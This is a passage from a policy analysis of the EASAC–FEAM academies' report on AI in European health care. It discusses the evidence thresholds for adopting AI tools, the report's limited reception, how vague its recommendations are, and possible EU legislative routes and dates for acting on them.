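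With these numbers, introducing the product everywhere is best only if it has more than about an 82% chance of working. If the trial took two years, the threshold would fall to about 67%, because patients would wait longer for a product that might help them. The calculation leaves out the cost of the trial and assumes that the trial gives a clear answer, which the trial of AI Consult didn't. It also assumes that a country that skips the trial would never withdraw a bad product. Good monitoring could correct some mistakes, but it would miss many moderate ones.

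On this reasoning, von der Leyen has a strong case for AI-supported mammography in countries where two radiologists now read each image. The academies have the stronger case on most language models, because a model that scores well on stored questions is still far less than 82% likely to succeed with patients. A single EU target for "adoption" would treat both kinds of AI alike.

### How the report has been received

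The academies' report has drawn little documented response. Speakers on the two launch panels included Anca Scortariu and Andreia Oliveira from the Commission, Sascha Marschang for hospitals and Bianca Pop for patients. The programme listed no company representatives or members of the European Parliament. EASAC's announcement names the speakers but doesn't report their views, and their attendance doesn't mean their organisations support the recommendations.

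Most of the published reaction is press coverage and notices from the academies, such as the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Can We Entrust our Health to Artificial Intelligence?* Redacción Médica was still covering the report on 11 November. There is no sign of a formal reply from the Commission, Parliament, industry or patient groups.

Parliament's European Science-Media Hub quoted Luis Martí-Bonmatí in an article on 2 December, but introduced him as a hospital radiologist and the scientific director of EUCAIM, not as the working group's co-chair. This lack of acknowledgement doesn't prove that the report had no influence, since only about nine weeks had passed since its launch and officials can use advice without citing it. A clearer sign of influence would be a Commission proposal that made evaluation of net benefit a condition of EU funding.

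### How specific the recommendations are

EASAC's list of the ten recommendations doesn't name a responsible body, a particular law, a cost or a deadline for any of them. The second, for EU-wide guidelines, comes closest to naming an instrument, but EASAC doesn't specify who should write them. The fourth, seventh and ninth all involve spending, but EASAC gives no amounts. It mentions the AI Act and the other laws in its three general calls to policymakers, not in the list.

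ICT&health criticised some of CPME's requests as "very generic", and the same objection applies to the EASAC–FEAM report. The academies had reason to stay general, both because the working group disagreed and because precise legal advice dates quickly. The Digital Omnibus would have made a recommendation built around the AI Act's original deadline of August 2027 for medical devices out of date before publication.

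Even so, several of the recommendations fit decisions that already have a date. The matches below are one way to make them concrete, and the academies haven't endorsed them:

| Recommendation | Who could act | Possible route | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prove added value | Parliament and the Council | Stronger evidence rules in the revised device regulations | Parliament's vote, planned for early 2027 |
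| 5. Learning health system | Commission and national governments | Published patient outcomes from the AI screening centres | End of 2029 |
| 6. Share data | National health data access bodies | European Health Data Space | 26 March 2029 |
| 8. Public trust | Parliament and the Council | A duty to tell patients when a medical device uses AI | 2 August 2028, when high-risk duties for devices begin |
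| 9. Research priorities | Parliament, the Council and the Commission | Research programmes in the next EU budget | 1 January 2028 |

The first of these would be the hardest to get adopted, because Parliament and the Council are revising device law to simplify it, and a new requirement for evidence would add to companies' costs. Health services could instead require the evidence before they pay. That would avoid the problem, but a company could still sell an untested product in the countries that required the least evidence.

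The screening centres are an easier place to start because the Commission is already organising them. In return for EU funding, it could require each centre to choose a comparison group and publish its results, including disappointing ones. This would cost far less than testing every product in every hospital.

The academies would first need to know whom to address about the measures that depend on national governments. At the January meeting, Commission officials were still asking governments whether they had a national plan for AI in health and which authority was in charge of it.
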